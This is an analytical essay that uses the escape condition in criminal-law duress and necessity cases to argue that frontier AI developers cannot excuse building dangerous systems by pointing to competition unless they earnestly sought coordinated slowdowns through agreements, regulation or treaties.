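# The escape condition in duress excuses and AI developers' duty to seek coordination

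## The excuse AI developers offer and the condition that can defeat it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They say openly that the technology could do enormous harm, yet they continue to build it. When people ask why, they tend to answer that if they stopped, others would build the same systems less carefully, so stopping would protect no one. Criminal lawyers and moral philosophers often excuse people who say that pressure left them no choice, but not those who had a reasonable way out and did not take it. For AI developers, the question is whether seeking a joint slowdown with their rivals, through agreement, law or treaty, was such a way out, and whether they have tried hard enough to take it.

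Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the developers' claim plainly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he wrote. He added that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he did not see how anyone could persuade them not to. Anthropic goes further in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. It argues that if one developer paused for safety while others pressed on without strong protections, this could lead to "a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine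 that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

Other companies' staff talk the same way. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that ever become necessary. In the text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), they describe each company and each country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on, whatever the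 others do, yet all of them end up worse off than if they had all held back. Anyone who describes the race that way grants that a joint slowdown would be better for the racers themselves, and therefore that coordination is the place to look for a way out.

These remarks belong to different defences, though. Developers who say that others would build it anyway are claiming that stopping would make no difference. Those who say that careless developers would then lead are claiming that stopping would do harm. Those who speak of intense pressure are claiming that nobody could fairly expect a company to stop, whatever the effects.

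### Duress, necessity and the courier

Suppose that one morning a man gives a courier a package of heroin and tells her that his friends will put her brother in hospital unless she delivers it across town by evening. She knows the man is violent and has good reason to believe him. She does believe him, and she makes the delivery.

Her defence would be duress, an excuse for a wrong done because of a threat of serious harm that the person could not reasonably be expected to resist. Necessity is a closely related defence for a wrong done to avoid a greater or unbearable harm that arises from circumstances. A hiker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard would plead necessity. Competition between AI companies looks more like the blizzard than like the man with the package, since no rival is threatening Anthropic to make it train a model. The difference matters little here. In *R.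 v. Ryan* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada limited duress to threats made to compel the offence, but it based both defences on the same principle, that the person realistically had no choice.

That court treats both as excuses. An excuse spares someone blame for an act that was still wrong, whereas a justification makes the act permissible. Someone who hits an attacker to save her own life has, on the usual view, done nothing wrong. The judges in *Ryan* considered who gets hurt. Self-defence harms the attacker, who brought it on himself, while duress and necessity generally harm an innocent third party. The courier, for example, harms whoever ends up with the heroin, not the man who threatened her. The judges concluded that self-defence should be easier to claim than duress. They require a person under duress to have had no other lawful way out, but do not require this of a person defending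 herself.

The AI case roughly resembles the courier's. Rival companies create the pressure, and the risk from dangerous systems falls on the public, who put no such pressure on anyone. But a developer, unlike the courier, can claim to be acting partly on behalf of the people it puts at risk, because a careless rival's system would endanger them too. Every developer that pleads competitive pressure also adds to the pressure on the others.

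Suppose the courier's route passes a police station. Officers are standing outside, nobody is following her, and a phone call would get her brother to safety. If she drives past, most people would stop excusing her. In *Perka v The Queen* (1984), a Canadian case about necessity, Justice Dickson based the defence on the injustice of punishing a person who had "no other viable or reasonable choice available". The courier had such a choice. Under the escape condition, duress or necessity fails if a reasonable way to avoid both the harm and the wrong was available. Canadian judges speak of "no safe avenue of escape", and they ask what a reasonable person in the accused's situation would have concluded. The police station would not be a reasonable way out if the officers were in the gang's pay or a gang member sat in the passenger seat.

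Berger (2002) argued in *A Choice Among Values* that necessity is properly a justification rather than an excuse. A developer who says that careless developers would lead if it stopped also seems to be claiming a justification, that building is the lesser evil. The escape condition applies to this claim too, but in a different way. If another option would have avoided both evils or made both smaller, then building was only the lesser of the two evils the developer chose to compare.

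### The argument in three premises

The case against the developers runs as follows.

1. A person who does wrong under pressure loses the excuse if a reasonable way out was available and she did not take it.
2. For frontier developers, seeking coordination was such a way out. To seek coordination is to take steps towards a joint solution that no single company can bring about alone.
3. Developers have not taken that way out, or have not taken it adequately.

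If all three are true, competition does not excuse developers for building systems that they themselves consider dangerous.

Premise 2 is about seeking coordination, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The courier only has to walk into the police station and ask for help. If the police send her away and she has nowhere else to turn, she regains her excuse. Similarly, a developer that tries in earnest to reach an agreement and fails might go on building with its excuse intact, provided it had no other option. If it had never tried, it would not have that excuse.

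Much of the public dispute over "Pacing the Frontier" is about one premise or another. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gathered the main objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American laboratories paced themselves. A developer could use that question to answer premise 2, arguing that a way out was never available if somebody else could close it. The plea that an attempt would have been futile is also a reply to premise 2.

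Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies, "They could just stop." If he is right, the developers are in a worse position, because they had a simpler way out and their critics don't need premise 2. Other critics suspect that large companies ask for rules to keep smaller competitors out. That suspicion bears on premise 3, which a developer will answer by pointing to what it has signed, offered and lobbied for. The critics will say that these efforts were never meant to succeed.

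Premise 1 is harder to attack. A developer might say that morality is more forgiving than law, and that a person who is frightened enough deserves no blame even if she drives past the station. That is plausible for a courier with an hour to think, but much less so for a company with directors, lawyers and years to consider the matter.

A developer can also accept all three premises and deny that it is doing anything wrong, in which case it needs no excuse. According to Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and has promised to stop if that ceases to be true. Mowshowitz complains that he can find no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why he expects to notice in time if it turns out to be false. If Amodei is right, Anthropic has nothing to excuse, at least on safety. The argument applies to developers who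 think the race is dangerous and run it anyway. Some of their own staff describe it that way. The Next Web quotes Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, on "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", meaning a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

The argument also rests on assumptions that favour the developers. In *Ryan* the judges required a threat of death or bodily harm, required that the harm done be no greater than the harm threatened, and refused the defence to anyone who had joined a criminal group knowing that it might coerce her. A company that fears for its revenue and influence, and that entered the race knowing the pressure it might face, would have difficulty meeting any of these conditions. If we nevertheless assume that competitive pressure can excuse, only the escape condition is in question, and a developer that fails it has no excuse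 even on the most generous view of its situation.

This report uses the law of duress to judge conduct morally, not to predict the outcome of a trial. Judges have had to decide, with someone's liberty at stake, what counts as a way out, how a frightened person should have seen it and how much danger she had to accept in taking it. Everyday moral talk is rarely that specific. The legal tests therefore offer detailed standards for judging conduct, and someone who applies them to a company can depart from them where a court's reasons do not apply.

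### Pauses, slowdowns and the candidate ways out

A pause stops some defined class of AI training or research for a time. A slowdown, which the companies call "pacing", limits the speed of that work. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that, for Amodei, pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He does not use the term to mean halting training or technical progress.

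A unilateral pause is one that a developer begins regardless of what others do. The developer can still announce that it will start again if nobody follows. A conditional pause is one that a developer says it will begin, or continue, only if named others do the same. Slowdowns can also be unilateral or conditional. Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model by at least six weeks was a unilateral delay. Amodei announced it on 30 November 2026 in a post that Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduced.

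The candidates for a way out differ mainly in how many other people have to move.

| Way out | What the developer would do | Who else must act |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping alone | Begin a unilateral pause | Nobody |
| A conditional offer | Announce that it will pause if named rivals do the same, and on what terms | The named rivals |
| An industry agreement | Negotiate common limits with other developers | The rivals, and perhaps the authorities that enforce competition law |
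| Regulation | Ask for binding rules on every developer in a country, and help to design them | Legislators and regulators |
| A treaty | Press its government to negotiate limits with other states | Governments, including hostile ones |
| Public advocacy | Tell the public about the danger and ask for its support | Voters and the officials who answer to them |

A developer could pursive several of these at once, and a conditional offer might well be the first step towards an industry agreement. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett outlined an early scheme for such an agreement, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model fails. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", of September 2026, covers more than one row. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, which he thinks would require the US government to waive its antitrust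 rules, and he compares a possible international speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT treaties, which capped nuclear missiles. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the only step in the essay that Anthropic takes on its own is letting outside evaluators into its offices, and that the slowing itself depends on others.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called in June 2026 for regulation requiring advanced models to be tested for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. The best-known example of public advocacy comes from outside the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for an open letter seeking a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), according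 to the Center for AI Safety.

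## How courts decide whether there was a way out

Whether any of these routes would defeat a developer's excuse depends on what counts as a way out. Judges have mostly decided this in cases about frightened people with little time and few resources, so their reasoning matters more here than the outcomes.

Nicole Ryan was the accused in *R. v. Ryan*. Her husband assaulted her, threw things at her head and threatened to kill her, at least once a week. He often told her that he would kill her and their daughter if she tried to leave. Over seven months she spoke to at least three men she hoped would kill him. One took $25,000 and then refused to go ahead without more money. Another was an undercover police officer, to whom she gave $2,000, an address and a photograph. The murder was never committed, but prosecutors charged her with counselling it.

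When a Nova Scotia woman was tried for trying to have her husband killed, the judge considered whether she had had an "obvious safe avenue of escape", according to the judgment published by Nova Scotia Courts. He noted that she was 38, had two university degrees and was one of nine children, suggesting that she had places to go. He still found that she reasonably believed she had no other safe way out, and he acquitted her. The Supreme Court of Canada held that duress was not open to her because her husband had not been trying to make her commit a crime. All but one of the judges then voted to end the prosecution rather than put her through another trial. The Court did not base its ruling on whether she could have escaped.

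Her husband had threatened to punish her if she left, and she had already asked the police and other agencies for help, which may explain how she could have had no way out for seven months. The agencies had treated her problem as a "civil matter". The majority called it "disquieting" that the authorities seemed much quicker to protect Mr Ryan than they had been to respond to her. It made that remark while explaining why a new trial would be unfair, and did not rule on whether the police had been a way out for her.

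### The elements of duress

The judges in *Ryan* used the case to tidy up a defence that Parliament and the courts had built in pieces. As the Supreme Court of Canada restated it, a person can rely on duress only if

- someone threatened death or bodily harm, now or in the future, to her or to someone else;
- she reasonably believed that the person would carry out the threat;
- she had no safe avenue of escape;
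- the threat and the threatened harm were close together in time;
- the harm she did was no greater than the harm threatened, and she put up the resistance that society expects;
- she had not joined a conspiracy or group that she knew might coerce her into crime.

Escape once mattered much less. Section 17 of Canada's Criminal Code used to cover only threats of immediate death or injury from someone who was present during the crime, and people in that position rarely have a way out. The court struck out both limits in *R. v. Ruzic* (2001), the case of a woman who had carried heroin from Belgrade to Toronto because a man had threatened to harm her mother. According to a textbook chapter, *Self-Defence, Necessity, and Duress*, the court feared that the old wording could convict people who had no other reasonable choice. But Ruzic's errand took several days, which gave her time to look for a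 way out. Once the defence covered threats of later harm, judges needed another way to tell whether the accused had been forced, and they relied on escape and timing. This matters for companies because they have felt the pressure of competition for years, so they may also have had time to look for a way out.

The Supreme Court of Canada also tied escape to the accused's belief in the threat. It said that she cannot reasonably believe the threat would be carried out if she had a safe way out and the harm was not close in time. What matters is whether she could reasonably expect to suffer the harm, and she could not if she was able to get beyond the reach of the man threatening her, however serious he was. The same evidence therefore often settles both whether her belief was reasonable and whether she could escape. A threat of harm months away, for example, is less frightening and leaves more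 time to act.

Chief Justice Lamer gave the reason for the rule in *R. v. Hibbert* (1995). Lawrence Hibbert ran into an armed man who was looking for Hibbert's friend, Fitzroy Cohen. The man threatened Hibbert with a handgun and made him lead the way to Cohen's building and call Cohen down to the lobby. The man then shot Cohen four times, but Cohen survived. Hibbert said he had no opportunity to run away or warn Cohen. Lamer wrote that nobody can say an accused had "no real choice" if he had a chance to avoid the offence. Alexi's *What is the defence of duress?*, a page from a legal research service, reprints the passage as a later judge quoted it.

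On this reasoning, judges use the escape condition to decide whether the accused had a choice, rather than adding it as a further requirement once they have accepted that she had none. Someone who does not take an available way out may have been terrified, and her terror may count in her favour at sentencing, but she could have escaped instead of committing the crime.

### What a reasonable person would have seen

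Canadian judges use a modified objective standard to decide whether the accused had a way out. They consider what a reasonable person in her situation, with her relevant characteristics, would have perceived and done. If they considered only her beliefs, they would have to excuse anyone who sincerely thought herself trapped, however carelessly she had looked. Considering only whether a way out existed would lead them to convict people for missing one that nobody could have found.

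The judge or jury first works out what the accused knew, what she had seen and been told, and how long she had. They then imagine a reasonable person in that position, with the same knowledge and background. Finally, they decide whether that person would have concluded that she had no safe way out and no lawful alternative. If that person would have seen either, the defence fails, even if the accused honestly did not.

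Most of the argument is about which of the accused's characteristics the reasonable person shares. In *Ryan*, the Supreme Court of Canada referred to the accused's "personal characteristics and experience", and the trial judge mentioned age and background. Years of living with a violent man are part of a woman's experience and affect which ways out would look safe to her. Ordinary cowardice does not count, because the judges expected a reasonable person to have "some fortitude" and a normal resistance to the threat. In England, the Court of Appeal gave a fuller list in *R v Bowen* (1996), allowing juries to consider age, sex, pregnancy, serious physical disability and recognised mental illness, but not the fact that the accused was more timid or pliable than most people.

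Experience can also count against the accused, because it can provide a way out that most people would not have, as a locksmith's skill does in a locked room. For the same reason, a company that employs lawyers, lobbyists and AI policy specialists cannot ask people to judge it by what a newcomer would have noticed.

Suppose a stranger seizes the courier from the earlier example and her brother in the street and holds them in the back room of a restaurant. He orders her to deliver the heroin and says he will hurt her brother unless she returns within the hour. He then leaves them alone for ten minutes while he fetches the package. Behind a tall set of shelves is an unlocked door to a busy street. The stranger does not know who they are, so they would both be safe if they left through it. But they have never been there before, and they cannot see the door or any sign of it. The courier can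 still rely on duress because a reasonable person in her position would not have noticed the way out.

If she used to work in that kitchen, the reasonable person would know about the door too, and the defence would fail unless something else stopped her from leaving. Suppose instead that she has never been there, but an exit sign is glowing above the shelves and she is too frightened to look up. A jury would probably expect a frightened person of ordinary firmness to look around at some point in ten minutes. If she didn't see the sign because she is nearly blind, the jury would have to imagine a reasonable person who is nearly blind.

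Some duress claims are too weak to reach a jury. In *R v Morningstar* (2016), also extracted in Alexi, a New Brunswick judge concluded that any properly instructed jury would find that a reasonable person with the accused's characteristics and experience had a safe way out. But if the accused can point to evidence that raises a reasonable doubt, Canadian prosecutors have to prove that the defence fails. Courts give the accused the benefit of the doubt because a mistake could put an innocent person in prison. People judging an AI company's conduct have less reason to do the same.

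### Necessity and the burdensome alternative

In necessity cases, the corresponding rule requires that the accused had no reasonable legal alternative. In *Perka v The Queen*, smugglers carrying cannabis by sea from Colombia towards Alaska put in to the Canadian coast after engine trouble and bad weather. They unloaded the cargo because, they said, they feared that the ship would capsize. A jury acquitted them, but the Supreme Court agreed that they needed a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury to consider whether they could have saved themselves lawfully. Justice Dickson applied a strict standard, under which necessity was for conduct "remorselessly compelled by normal human instincts". If the smugglers had a reasonable lawful course, instinct had not compelled them to break the law.

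In *R. v. Latimer* (2001), the court upheld the murder conviction of Robert Latimer, a Saskatchewan farmer who had killed his twelve-year-old daughter Tracy. She had severe cerebral palsy and was in constant pain. Her doctors had proposed another major operation, and he could not bear to put her through it. The court held that he had at least one reasonable alternative, which was to keep caring for her and relieve her pain as far as possible. A feeding tube would have improved her health and allowed her to take stronger painkillers, and a group home where she had recently stayed might have helped. The judges accepted that he may have found that prospect unbearably sad and demanding, but held that he still had to choose it. They also found that he faced no emergency, because Tracy's pain was a long-standing condition.

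Two points in *Latimer* bear on companies. First, a lawful option can be reasonable even if it is miserable. The judges said that a person must have run out of reasonable lawful options before she breaks the law, though she need not have reached the last resort imaginable. Second, the alternative does not have to solve the whole problem. A feeding tube counted as an alternative even though it would have left Tracy with much of her pain.

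The tests for duress and necessity differ, though. As the Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Ryan*, necessity requires an imminent danger, whereas a threat can support duress even if the harm would come later. Judges also consider the accused's characteristics when deciding whether conduct under duress was proportionate to the threat, but not when deciding proportionality in necessity cases.

### England and the United States

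English courts ask whether the accused could have taken "evasive action". In *R v Hasan* (2005), the accused said that a violent man had threatened to harm him and his family unless he burgled a house. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, restored his conviction. Lord Bingham wanted juries to be told that if the accused did not reasonably expect the harm to follow immediately or almost immediately, there could be little doubt that he could have avoided committing the crime, for example by going to the police.

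Lord Bingham came close to presuming that a person with time has a way out. Ruzic had several days between the threat and her arrival at the airport in Toronto, so she would have found that presumption hard to answer. The Canadian judges treated the delay as one piece of evidence about whether she had any real options. Lord Bingham's approach is easier to apply, but harsher on people who have time but can't reach anyone able to help.

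In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, published the Model Penal Code as a template for US state criminal law. Section 2.09 gives the accused a defence if someone coerced her with force, or the threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation" could not have resisted. It has no separate escape condition, but a jury can still count a chance to escape against the accused, because a reasonably firm person who could simply leave would not give in to the threat. The jury weighs that chance along with everything else, and no rule says that missing it defeats the defence. Under the code's official commentary, the jury may take into account the accused's size, strength, age and health, but not her temperament. Many American courts have kept the separate escape condition. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), a case about prisoners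 who had broken out of jail, the US Supreme Court held that duress and necessity both fail if the accused had a lawful alternative that would have avoided the threatened harm.

The three systems also differ on people who exposed themselves to the danger. In *Ryan* the Supreme Court of Canada treated this partly as a question of escape. A defendant who actually knew that her associates might coerce her cannot say that she had no safe way out, because she could have stayed away from them. Under *Hasan* she loses the defence if she ought to have foreseen the coercion. Under the Model Penal Code she generally loses it if she recklessly put herself in a situation where duress was probable.

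### Four questions about any claimed way out

No court sets them out as a list, but four questions recur in these cases.

1. Did the person know of the way out, or should she have known?
2. Could she have taken it safely?
3. Would it have removed the threat?
4. Was its cost reasonable?

A way out has to pass all four tests before it defeats the excuse. The hidden door in the restaurant failed the knowledge test. Leaving home failed the safety test for Nicole Ryan, because her husband had said he would kill her if she left. A safe way out may still leave the threat in place. The courier in the original story, whose brother was at home across town, could have thrown the package in a river and caught a train. She would have been safe, but the man's friends would still have put her brother in hospital. A Quebec judge had this in mind when he considered whether the accused had missed a chance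 "to escape or to render the threat ineffective", and the Supreme Court of Canada quoted his words with approval. Under the modified objective standard, courts judge a way out by what a reasonable person would have expected of it at the time, so it need not have been certain to work.

Canadian judges speak of a *safe* avenue of escape, and an escape can be safe even if it leaves the person much worse off. Going to the police is unsafe if the courier would probably be beaten for it, but not merely because she would lose her job, miss a flight or have to explain herself to her family. People tend to confuse such losses with danger, and companies have a particular interest in doing so. A developer that would lose revenue, staff or its leading position by taking a way out needs a further argument to show that the way out was unsafe, and for whom.

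A way out can be reasonable even if taking it means a loss. Judges excuse people who had no real choice, and a choice is still real when one of the options hurts. If the courier delivers the heroin instead of escaping, whoever buys it bears a risk so that she can avoid a loss. The more serious that risk, the greater the loss she can fairly be asked to accept. Losing a month's wages is a lot to ask of her if the package holds stolen watches, but very little if it holds a bomb. Judges usually make this comparison when they consider proportionality, but it also affects what counts as a reasonable alternative.

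Canadian judges also accept threats against people other than the accused, as they did for Ruzic and her mother. This helps the accused because fewer escape routes are good enough. A route has to protect the person under threat, not just the accused, and she may not be free to gamble with that person's safety as she might with her own. But her own losses become a weaker reason for rejecting a route. If she could save her brother by giving up her savings, she can hardly say that the price was too high because the savings were hers.

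Developers who say they are protecting the public from more careless rivals are claiming to protect the same people they put at risk. Latimer is a closer model for that than the courier, because he said he was sparing the child he killed. In such a case, an alternative's effect on the public bears on whether it removes the threat, while the company's losses bear on its cost. A developer that confuses the two can end up counting its own losses as the public's.

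## When the law requires turning to the authorities first

For most people under threat, the obvious way out is to go to the police. Judges generally expect the accused to have done so before committing a crime, or to explain why she did not. They have made exceptions for people whom the police could not protect, people with good reason to distrust the police, and people who had already asked for help without receiving it. An AI developer's nearest equivalent to the police is a government with power over its rivals. In cases about political protest, some American judges have had to decide whether asking a government to act counts as a way out even when it will probably refuse.

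### Police who may be unable to help

Two teenagers, Linda Hudson and Elaine Taylor, were the main prosecution witnesses at the trial that followed a 1969 pub fight in Salford, England. A group of men warned Hudson that they would cut her up if she told on the defendant, and she passed the warning to Taylor. At court, the girls saw one of the men, who had a reputation for violence, in the gallery. Neither identified the defendant, and he went free. Prosecutors then charged the two witnesses with perjury. The trial judge told the jury that duress was no defence, because nobody could have carried out the threat in a courtroom with police officers present.

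In *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales quashed both convictions, noting that the men who made the threat could have carried it out in the streets of Salford the same night. The prosecution had argued that anyone who passes up a chance to ask for police protection should lose the defence. The court thought this rule far too severe. It did not distinguish between police who could provide effective protection and police who could not, and it would have limited duress to people whom the threatener was holding captive and people who had no time to reach the police.

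They replaced it with a more flexible test. Prosecutors can defeat the defence by proving that the accused passed up an opportunity "reasonably open to him to render the threat ineffective". In deciding whether the opportunity was reasonably open, the jury should consider his age, his circumstances and any risk in taking it.

The judges decided only that a jury should have considered whether the police would have protected Hudson and Taylor. Lord Bingham thought even that was too generous. He said in *Hasan* that he could not accept that a witness in a courtroom had no opportunity to avoid giving in. His objection has some force, since Hudson and Taylor could have told the judge about the man in the gallery. But that would have helped them only if someone had protected them for weeks afterwards, and it is hard to say how confident two frightened teenagers should have been of that.

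### Couriers who distrusted the police

Marijana Ruzic, who carried heroin from Belgrade to Toronto because of a threat to her mother, had a different reason for not going to the police. She thought the local police were crooked, according to vLex's *Criminal Law*, a note on her case. On her account, the Serbian police also could not protect her mother, according to the summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ruzic* (2001). According to the vLex note, a man called Marko Markovic accosted her in the street, telephoned her repeatedly, burned her arm with a lighter and injected her with a drug that made her ill. She also thought that he had been a paid killer during the war.

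The Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Her Majesty the Queen v. Marijana Ruzic* (2001) shows that the judges upheld her acquittal. Their main ruling was about the wording of the Criminal Code, so the case does not establish that distrust of the police is always enough. They also recognised that someone could easily invent such a story. In a passage reprinted in the online digest *Regina v Ruzic*, they told courts to apply "reasonable, but strict standards" because a false claim of duress may be hard to check.

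Ruzic could have told Canadian officials everything when she landed. She had no particular reason to think they were corrupt, but they had no power to protect her mother in Belgrade. An American developer could make a similar argument about its own government, which can restrain the company's American competitors but has no direct authority over laboratories in China. However, a developer under pressure from both could still ask the government for help with its American competitors.

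The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, examined distrust of the police more closely in *United States v. Contento-Pachon* (1984). Contento-Pachon drove a taxi in Bogotá. A passenger, Jorge, offered him a driving job, then proposed that he swallow balloons of cocaine and carry them to the United States. About a week later, Contento-Pachon refused. Jorge then recited details of Contento-Pachon's private life and said that his wife and three-year-old child would die unless he cooperated. Contento-Pachon swallowed 129 balloons. Jorge told him that someone would watch him throughout the journey. When the plane stopped in Panama, he said nothing to the authorities because he thought the police there were as corrupt as those in Colombia. In Los Angeles, he agreed to let customs officers X-ray his stomach.

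The trial judge refused to let the jury hear about duress, reasoning that Contento-Pachon could have gone to the police or fled before he swallowed anything. The appeal judges reversed that decision by two votes to one. They held that a jury should decide whether someone in his position might believe that drug traffickers were paying some of the Bogotá police. A jury might also find that fleeing was not a reasonable option, because he would have had to leave his job, pack his possessions and take his wife and small child somewhere the traffickers could not reach.

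Judge Coyle dissented, noting that Contento-Pachon had spent long periods away from the traffickers in the weeks before the flight and had not tried to get help. The majority conceded that the evidence could support a guilty verdict, but said that the jury, not the judge, should decide whether to believe Contento-Pachon.

Later defendants in the same court were less successful when they could not explain why they had not alerted the authorities. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Davalos* (2003), a man caught importing marijuana lost the defence after waiting more than five hours at the border to tell officials that he had acted under duress. According to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Cristopher Ibarra-Pino* (2011), another driver, who tried to bring in 69 kilograms of the drug, could not put duress to the jury because he offered no evidence that he could not safely have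 contacted the police. By contrast, the Ninth Circuit (2012) held that a prisoner, Lippitt, did not need to seek help from prison officials whom he accused of corruption. He alleged that they had shown inmates another prisoner's records to provoke an attack.

So distrust of the authorities can excuse a failure to go to them first, but the accused has to point to something that makes the distrust reasonable. A company that says its government is too enthusiastic about AI to restrain anyone would likewise need evidence about that government, and it is much better placed to collect it than a taxi driver in Bogotá was.

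### Prisoners who complain, escape and stay away

Prisoners live among the officials who are supposed to protect them, so courts often know whether they complained and what happened next. Marsha Lovercamp and another woman, Ms Wynashe, had been in a California institution for about two and a half months. They said a group of inmates had continually threatened them with sexual assault, and they had complained several times without result. One day ten or fifteen of these inmates confronted the two women, fought with them and said they would be back. The women left the institution and got as far as a hayfield a few yards away.

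Their trial judge would not let them present this as a defence. In *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), the California Court of Appeal reversed Lovercamp's conviction and set out a limited defence of necessity for escaped prisoners. The prisoner must face a specific threat of death, forcible sexual attack or substantial injury in the immediate future. She must have had no time to complain, or there must be "a history of futile complaints" that makes it unrealistic to expect any result from complaining. She must also have had no time or opportunity to go to court. Finally, she must use no violence against staff or other innocent people while escaping, and must report to the authorities as soon as she is safe.

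The Californian judges had read a series of cases in which courts asked much more of prisoners. In a Missouri case, *State v. Green*, inmates had repeatedly raped Green, and the authorities had told him to fight, submit or go over the fence. A group then threatened him again, and he escaped that evening. The majority held that he should have reported the new threat, since he had several hours to do so. A dissenting judge called that possibility illusory, given the answer Green had received before. The Californian judges adopted much the same view as the dissent. This view seems clearly right, because a person who has received that answer learns little by asking the same officials again.

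The *Lovercamp* judges also considered a Michigan ruling that the solution to prison rape was "some kind of penological reform". They assumed that in ordinary cases a prisoner need not wait for reform, and said it was unrealistic to expect these two women to do so. Reform would have come too late for them. A developer could use the same reasoning if a rival were about to release something dangerous and legislation would take years. That would be harder if the developer had spent those years competing without asking for the legislation.

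Lovercamp's last condition, prompt surrender, became the main issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bailey* (1980). In August 1976, four men escaped from the District of Columbia jail by climbing out of a window and down a knotted bedsheet. They stayed free for between one month and three and a half months. Three of them were tried together. They gave evidence that guards let frequent fires burn in their cellblock, and two of them described beatings and death threats from guards.

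The trial judge kept asking the escapees what they had done after getting out. Clifford Bailey said that he had "had the jail officials called several times" but still feared for his life. Ronald Cooley said that his "people" had tried to contact the authorities but never reached anyone. Ralph Walker said that he had telephoned the FBI three times, and that an agent could not promise he wouldn't be sent back to the same jail. James Cogdell said at his own trial that he "may have written letters", and the judge told him that he could testify only about what he had actually done.

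The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, holding that an escaped prisoner who pleads duress or necessity must offer evidence of a bona fide effort to surrender or return as soon as the pressure has lost its force. The majority reasoned that escape is a continuing offence, which a prisoner commits by staying away as well as by leaving, so he needs an excuse for both. The ruling therefore left open whether conditions in the jail could have excused the men's departure.

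This requirement does not apply to every crime. In *Contento-Pachon*, the Ninth Circuit noted that courts seemed to require surrender to the authorities as a separate element only in prison escape cases. For other crimes, the judges thought the ordinary escape condition already covered this, because someone who can safely give herself up can also escape the threat.

AI development resembles staying out of jail after an escape more than a single delivery of heroin, because a company decides again and again to train a larger model and needs an excuse each time. If pressure from rivals excused the decision to start, that decision would remain excusable after the rivals stopped or a government bound all of them to the same limits, but the company would no longer have an excuse to continue. *Bailey* does not require the company to stop while the pressure continues, but the company does have to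 keep checking whether the pressure has eased.

### Protesters who could have lobbied

Political protesters who break the law sometimes plead necessity, and prosecutors reply that the protesters could have lobbied for a change of policy instead. Critics make a similar argument against AI developers.

In December 1989, thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted "keep America's tax dollars out of El Salvador" and splashed fake blood on the walls. Three of them appealed against their convictions for obstructing the office and disobeying a federal officer. They said they had acted to prevent more bloodshed in El Salvador, where the US government was involved. The trial judge accepted that their motives were purely humanitarian.

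In *United States v. Schoon* (1991, amended 1992), the Ninth Circuit still ruled out the defence. It held that necessity is never available for indirect civil disobedience, meaning a protest that breaks a law or interferes with a policy other than the one it opposes. The Tucson protesters did not object to the laws against obstructing tax offices. By contrast, people who sat at segregated lunch counters were breaking the rule they opposed, so theirs was direct civil disobedience.

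The judges reasoned that a policy Congress had validly adopted could not count as a harm merely because it existed. They added that disrupting a tax office would not stop the killing in El Salvador unless Congress then changed the policy, and that the protesters had a lawful alternative, which was to ask Congress for that change.

The judges were unusually strict on the last point. They accepted that a lawful alternative normally has to be reasonable. A prisoner in a burning jail does not have to wait in his cell because someone might conceivably rescue him. But they held that for a protest against government policy, the mere possibility of congressional action was enough, "regardless of the likelihood of the plea's success". They relied on *Dorrell*, an earlier case about a man who had trespassed on an air force base to protest against the MX missile. He had said that lobbying was futile,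 and the court had answered that he differed little from many others whose passionate beliefs the majority rejects.

In their original opinion in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit judges acknowledged more openly that they were making an exception. They wrote that courts had treated the requirement "differently in the political context", and that for a fleeing prisoner they would certainly have considered whether the alternative would work. Judge Fernandez agreed that these protesters should lose, but did not agree that the defence was unavailable in every such case.

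Judges in Washington State have been more forgiving. In October 2016, Kenneth Ward cut a padlock at a Kinder Morgan pipeline facility and closed a valve, stopping the flow of Canadian tar sands oil. He wanted to tell the jury that he had worked on environmental causes for more than 40 years and that most of his efforts had failed. He also had expert witnesses ready to testify that the fossil fuel industry's political influence made the usual legal routes unreasonable. The trial judge excluded all of this evidence, and a jury convicted him of burglary.

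In *State Of Washington v. Kenneth A. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals reversed Ward's conviction. It applied a test from an earlier case about a man who carried a gun illegally after someone had shot him. The test requires the accused to show that he had tried the legal alternative, had no time to try it, or had a history of futile attempts that showed its benefits were illusory. Ward had offered evidence that he had tried and failed, so the court held that a jury should have decided whether that evidence was enough.

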